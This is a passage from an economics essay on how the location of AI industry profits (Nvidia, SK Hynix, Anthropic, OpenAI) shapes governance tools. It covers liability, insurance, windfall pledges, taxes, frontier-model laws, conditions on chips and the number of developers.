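The letter compares open weights with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. When a researcher finds a flaw in a web server, the server's owner installs the fix because the flaw puts them at risk. Someone who uses a model to attack other people has no reason to install a better safeguard. The comparison therefore holds for mistakes that hurt a model's own users, but it does not hold for deliberate misuse.

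Misuse becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, but Nvidia benefits no less from free models. A free model that can write malware creates as much demand for chips as an equally popular one that can't. Open weights may also shift users' dependence from AI labs to chipmakers. A hospital that downloads a free model no longer relies on OpenAI, but it relies more on Nvidia if the model came from Nvidia's site and runs best on Nvidia's chips.

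### What a disaster would cost Nvidia

Nvidia would lose heavily if an AI disaster led governments to halt the industry. Data centres account for about 93 per cent of its sales, according to Tom's Hardware, and investors valued the company at around $4 trillion in mid-November. If a halt wiped out that value, a measure that lowered the chance of a halt by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $4 billion to Nvidia's shareholders. Nvidia's net income is about $22 billion a month, so a measure that cost a month's profit would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance by at least 0.55 percentage points.

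In one respect, Nvidia has a better safety incentive than any developer. A developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident, but Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and would lose sales if an accident halted AI development, no matter who caused it.

Still, Nvidia would bear only a small part of the total harm. If a disaster cost the world $100 trillion, losing the whole company would account for 4 per cent of that. Smaller disasters might cost it nothing. A wave of cyberattacks using open-weight models could even increase its sales because, as the signatories argue, defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

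Nvidia can do little to prevent a disaster by withholding its own models, since other developers would continue to publish theirs. It has much more influence as a supplier and investor, but using that influence to slow its customers down would mean giving up sales now to reduce an uncertain risk later.

An AI pause would hurt Nvidia, especially since it would still have to pay its suppliers. This gives Nvidia a reason to help prevent a disaster that might lead to a pause, but it could also lead the company to lobby against a pause that other people consider necessary.

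## How the location of profits changes the tools of governance

A rule can pressure the firm whose decisions create a risk, the firm that earns the profit, or both. In 2026 these were often different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI decided how to train and release some of the most capable models. Both made operating losses in the third quarter, while Nvidia and SK Hynix each earned more than $60 billion.

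### Liability stops at a firm's assets

Under liability law, a court can make a firm pay for harm it has caused. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that this directly addresses the main problem, that frontier AI endangers people who neither buy nor sell it. Weil was replying to three researchers who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

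*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that damages above what a firm owns don't deter it any further, because it can't pay them. A firm with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000.

Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $300 million would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $500 million of harm on average. But a developer with only $20 billion in assets would save just $100 million in expected damages (0.5 per cent of $20 billion), so it skips the precaution. Taking it would save the developer money only if it had more than $60 billion in assets.

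That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts consider the precaution reasonable, taking it frees the developer from the whole 1 per cent risk of having to pay, and $30 billion in assets is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe under negligence. However, a careful developer then pays nothing for the $500 million of expected harm that remains, so it may release a model whose benefits don't justify the risk. The court also has to know which precautions were reasonable, and that is hard when developers are still discovering the risks.

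Liability therefore deters a developer less if its suppliers and customers take most of the profit. Anthropic could pay for the accident in this example with its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, but a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost several times its market value. Most of that value is expected profit, which could vanish after a disaster, and suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

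A developer that rents its equipment owns even less that victims could claim. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes deals in which a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. People who sued Anthropic presumably couldn't seize those chips. The deals have an obvious financial purpose, and nothing suggests Anthropic chose them to avoid liability.

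### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Weil proposes to deal with disasters too large for developers to pay for by charging them for near misses. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of damage, and the same failure had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $1 billion. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, which a large developer can pay, and this would give developers a reason to prevent such failures.

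American courts would have to change the law considerably to award punitive damages for harm that could have happened but didn't. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that no court has yet done so, and that punitive damages aren't available for ordinary negligence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests that governments announce the new rules before the first case, since developers can't respond to a penalty they don't expect. Part of the damages would go into an AI safety fund.

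The proposal fails if the first serious accident is also the catastrophe. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability works poorly for such risks. Liability also can't deal with the effects of a race. If a developer catches up with the leaders and they respond by taking less care, no court could sensibly make the newcomer pay for the accidents that follow.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Few developers would buy enough voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses the victim would otherwise bear.

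In the example of the $100 billion accident, full insurance would cost about $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The developer would save $500 million by spending $300 million, so it would take the precaution however few assets it had. But if the insurer can't check whether the developer has taken the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had when its own $20 billion was at stake. An insurer could probably verify how a developer stores its model weights, but it would find it harder to tell whether tired employees had tested a model properly the week before a release.

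Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that can't be sued for an accident has no claim to insure against. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) criticised a draft report on AI policy in California for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

Some insurers are already excluding AI from general liability policies, which leaves the loss with the policyholder, usually an adopter. A large bank may respond by demanding a safer model or a promise of compensation from the developer, but a small company may go bankrupt after an accident. If insurers also refused to cover frontier developers at any price, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban unless the government offered cover itself. If the government charged too little for that cover, developers could take risks at public expense, as the owners of insured banks could when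 the government undercharged them.

Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) shows that people whose assets cover all the harm they might do have the right incentives, both to take care and to avoid activities that aren't worth the risk. But a minimum also excludes some careful firms. In an example from Shavell's 1986 article, a chemical plant could cause losses of up to several million dollars, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out some companies that could easily pay the $100,000. A $100 billion minimum for AI developers would exclude all but a handful of companies.

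### Sharing liability along the chain

Courts could also hold a developer's suppliers or investors liable. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the suppliers or investors have their own assets and can control what the developer does.

Suppose the developer with $20 billion rents its computers from a cloud provider with $1 trillion, and the provider must pay whatever the developer can't. The $300 million precaution now saves the provider $400 million in expected damages. The provider would insist on the precaution, or even pay for it.

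A chip maker has the assets to pay for AI accidents but much less control over safety, since it sees little of what customers do with its chips. If it were liable, it would probably raise its prices for careful and careless developers alike, and it might refuse to supply start-ups whose safety it couldn't judge. Cloud providers know more about their customers, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with the developers they would have to inspect. The supplier and the developer may also each leave the safety work to the other, as happened under a weak rule in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

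A powerful supplier can demand that the developer reimburse it for any damages, but this promise is worthless if the developer has run out of money, which is the case that worries the supplier most.

Shared liability works worst when a start-up publishes a model's weights and a criminal runs the model on a private computer. The start-up has few assets, the chip maker has no control, and no cloud provider is involved.

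### A pledge to share windfalls

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms sign a binding pledge to donate part of their profits if these ever become extraordinarily large. The donation depends on a firm's annual profit before tax as a share of world output. The illustrative schedule has brackets like those of an income tax:

| Part of the firm's profit, as a share of world output | Share donated |
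|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm with a profit of 2 per cent of world output would donate 1 per cent of the second slice and 20 per cent of the third:

0.9% × 1% + 1% × 20% = 0.209% of world output,

or about a tenth of its profit.

The International Monetary Fund projects world output of $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. Donations would therefore start at a profit of $123.6 billion and rise steeply once profit passed $1.24 trillion. The table multiplies recent quarterly operating profits by four.

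| $ billion | Quarter | Annualised | Share of world output | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to October 2026 | 77.5 | 310 | 0.25% | 1.9 |
| SK Hynix, July–September | 62 | 248 | 0.20% | 1.2 |
| TSMC, July–September | 27 | 108 | 0.09% | 0 |
| Anthropic, April–June | 0.97 | 3.9 | 0.003% | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–September | −0.57 | −2.3 | below zero | 0 |

Even in its best quarter, Anthropic would have needed about 32 times its actual profit to reach the clause's first threshold. A pledge signed only by Anthropic and OpenAI would have raised nothing in 2026, and it would not have bound the two most profitable firms in the table. The clause is meant for firms that build or use AI systems that could earn a windfall. Nvidia might count because it trains its own models, but a memory maker hardly would. Signing is voluntary even for firms that qualify.

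O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for an unlikely future in which one firm earns more than 1 per cent of world output, so small donations in 2026 don't refute it. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company above the first threshold. A more serious problem is that the schedule applies to each firm separately. A single firm earning 1.2 per cent of world output would donate about $61 billion a year, while four firms along the supply chain earning 0.3 per cent each would donate less than $10 billion between them, even if they had all signed.

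The definition of profit also matters. The table uses operating profit, but the clause counts profit before tax, which includes Anthropic's accounting losses on its convertible notes. Those losses grow as the company's valuation rises, so a higher valuation would make it less likely to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider tying donations to a firm's market value, or having the firm give new shares to a charity once its value passes a set level. Either version could apply to Anthropic, which was worth $1.63 trillion in early December. Giving shares would be easier for a company with no profit because it takes no cash.

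Directors have to act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the pledge passes this test because a windfall is improbable and the goodwill is valuable. This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so it favours signing early. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the pledge takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated, and proposes preventing that concentration instead.

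The pledge also doesn't require developers to run any safety tests. It might make a race between them slightly less intense if they came to believe that a rival's success would benefit everyone.

### Taxing profits, computing or consumption

A profit tax can reach firms that would never sign a pledge. A 40 per cent tax on the memory maker's $15 of rent in the earlier example would raise $6, and the firm would still make the part. Real profit taxes are less precise because they also take some of the return that persuades companies to build new factories. They would also raise little from developers that lose money. The revenue goes mainly to the governments of countries where the profitable firms are, such as the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and a country that only uses AI gets much less.

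A tax on computing power would be easier to aim at large training runs. Who ends up paying it depends on whether chips are scarce. Suppose every chip is in use and renters will pay at most $8 an hour in total. If they owe a $1 tax, they will offer the owner only $7, so the owner bears the tax. If chips are plentiful and competition has pushed the rent down to the owner's cost of $4.92, the tax raises the total price to $5.92 and the renter bears it. The same tax could fall on cloud providers in 2026 and on developers or their customers once there is a glut. It would also make safety testing more expensive, unless officials exempted testing and could tell it from ordinary research.

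Governments can collect a consumption tax wherever the customers live, which would suit countries without AI companies. But the revenue depends on what buyers pay, which can be much less than what they gain. When the travel agency pays 10 cents for an answer that saves it $4.90, a 20 per cent tax raises 2 cents. Revenue would shrink if competition cut prices faster than use grew, and customers would probably bear most of the tax. The tax would not affect the developer's risky decisions or capture the hardware maker's rent.

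### Laws that bind developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three put their main duties on large developers of frontier models, which California and New York define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

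A revenue threshold covers OpenAI, which a profit threshold would exclude because the company is losing money. But a revenue threshold could exclude a start-up that raises $20 billion and trains a frontier model but sells nothing. California partly closes this gap by placing some duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever its revenue.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for developers of general-purpose models. Its strictest duties for them generally apply once training a model takes 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act also has rules for businesses and public bodies that adopt AI for high-risk purposes, such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. None of the four laws makes a chip or memory maker responsible for what developers do with its products.

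New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Such a fine won't persuade a developer to accept a delay that costs $100 million, although bad publicity might. The EU, by contrast, can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even the EU's fines lag behind a company that grows this fast, because they are capped at 3% of turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, less than a day's revenue by the third quarter. The limit will be many times higher in 2027. It also doesn't depend on profit. Three per cent of revenue is about a twentieth of Nvidia's net income, but a fine of that size would add to an unprofitable developer's losses.

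Models that never go on sale are harder to regulate. The EU AI Act's duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. California, however, requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend making developers tell the government about severe risks from internal use. Reporting to officials instead of the public would protect trade secrets, but the officials would have to rely on the developer's own account unless they or an auditor could examine the model.

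This kind of disclosure becomes more important if selling access stops being profitable. A developer that earned its money by developing drugs or trading in financial markets could keep its best model to itself for years, and a law that took effect only at release would not apply to the model during that time.

### Conditions on chips

Chips are a convenient place to impose conditions because so few companies can make the best ones. A government can also count advanced chips and track large shipments much more easily than it can track software. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest attaching basic safety and security conditions to the approval of data centres, and making access to American technology depend on cooperation with American security interests. For example, to keep getting chips, a cloud provider might have to protect model weights from theft and report very large training runs.

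Buyers will accept such conditions only while the chips are much better than the alternative. The same price ceiling applies, with the cost of compliance counted as part of the price. Suppose an hour on an American chip is worth $12 to a buyer and costs $5, while an hour on a Chinese chip is worth $6 and costs $3. The buyer gains $7 from the American chip and $3 from the Chinese one, so it will accept conditions that cost up to $4 an hour. If the Chinese chip improves until an hour on it is worth $9 at the same price, that limit falls to $1.

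The limit also falls to $1 if the American seller raises its price from $5 to $8. A chip maker that charges the most its customers will pay leaves no room for safety conditions, so it has a financial reason to oppose them, in addition to wanting to sell to as many customers as possible. Whatever its motives, Nvidia left some room in 2026 by charging less than its customers would have paid.

Custom chips are a smaller problem for regulators than Chinese chips, because Google and Amazon still rely on TSMC and a few memory makers. But new conditions can't easily cover chips that companies already own. They will also fail to cover a growing number of dangerous models as better methods reduce the computing power needed to train them.

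Suppliers have another reason not to punish developers. The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia, TSMC, AMD and Broadcom were among six companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering. Broadcom also backs much of the debt that pays for Anthropic's rented chips, including most of a $35 billion deal. If Broadcom stopped supplying Anthropic over a safety violation, it could lose a customer, see its Anthropic shares fall in value and have to repay Anthropic's lenders. A government that wants suppliers to enforce safety conditions would probably have to make violations expensive for the suppliers too.

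### The government as a customer

Governments can also refuse to buy models that don't meet their safety requirements. This puts pressure directly on developers, and the requirements can spread if private customers copy them. The pressure depends on how much a developer needs the contract, and one with large profits elsewhere can turn it down. If special tests cost $200 million and the contract brings in $50 million, a developer will decline unless the tests also help it win other customers.

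Governments can also use their purchasing power against a developer's own safety rules. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March. According to Hindustan Times, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic, a judge in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case, and both sides are appealing.

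The government said Anthropic was endangering national security, so each side could claim to be defending safety. A developer with thinner margins might have given in sooner. Whether that would have been good depends on whose judgment about military AI one trusts, but a profitable developer is harder for a government to push in either direction.

### Few firms or many

A government can supervise four frontier developers much more closely than it can supervise forty. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing a dangerous model to thieves, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is about 8 per cent with four developers and 55 per cent with forty. Four companies can also agree on common safety practices more easily. Gertz and Kilcrease want the government to clarify when competition law allows developers to share safety information, and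 how much concentration it will accept.

They also warn that a company can become too big to fail. Suppose a developer's carelessness is likely to cost the public $20 billion, but shutting the developer down would disrupt hospitals and banks and cost $50 billion. The government won't shut it down, and the developer knows this. Officials could fine its owners or replace its managers while the service continues, but they would be wary of a fine large enough to bankrupt the company. Anthropic, for example, owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft more than $269 billion in minimum payments over the coming years, so its bankruptcy would hurt them.

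Minimum asset requirements, compulsory insurance and expensive audits would reduce the number of developers, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Exempting small firms helps them survive but leaves more of the industry unsupervised.

Easy switching partly solves this problem. It keeps developers' prices down and makes each developer easier to replace. In June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 for everyone, its customers could move much of their work to another model, which they couldn't have done if there had been only one frontier developer. A threat to stop TSMC's production would be far less believable, because no other company could take over its orders.
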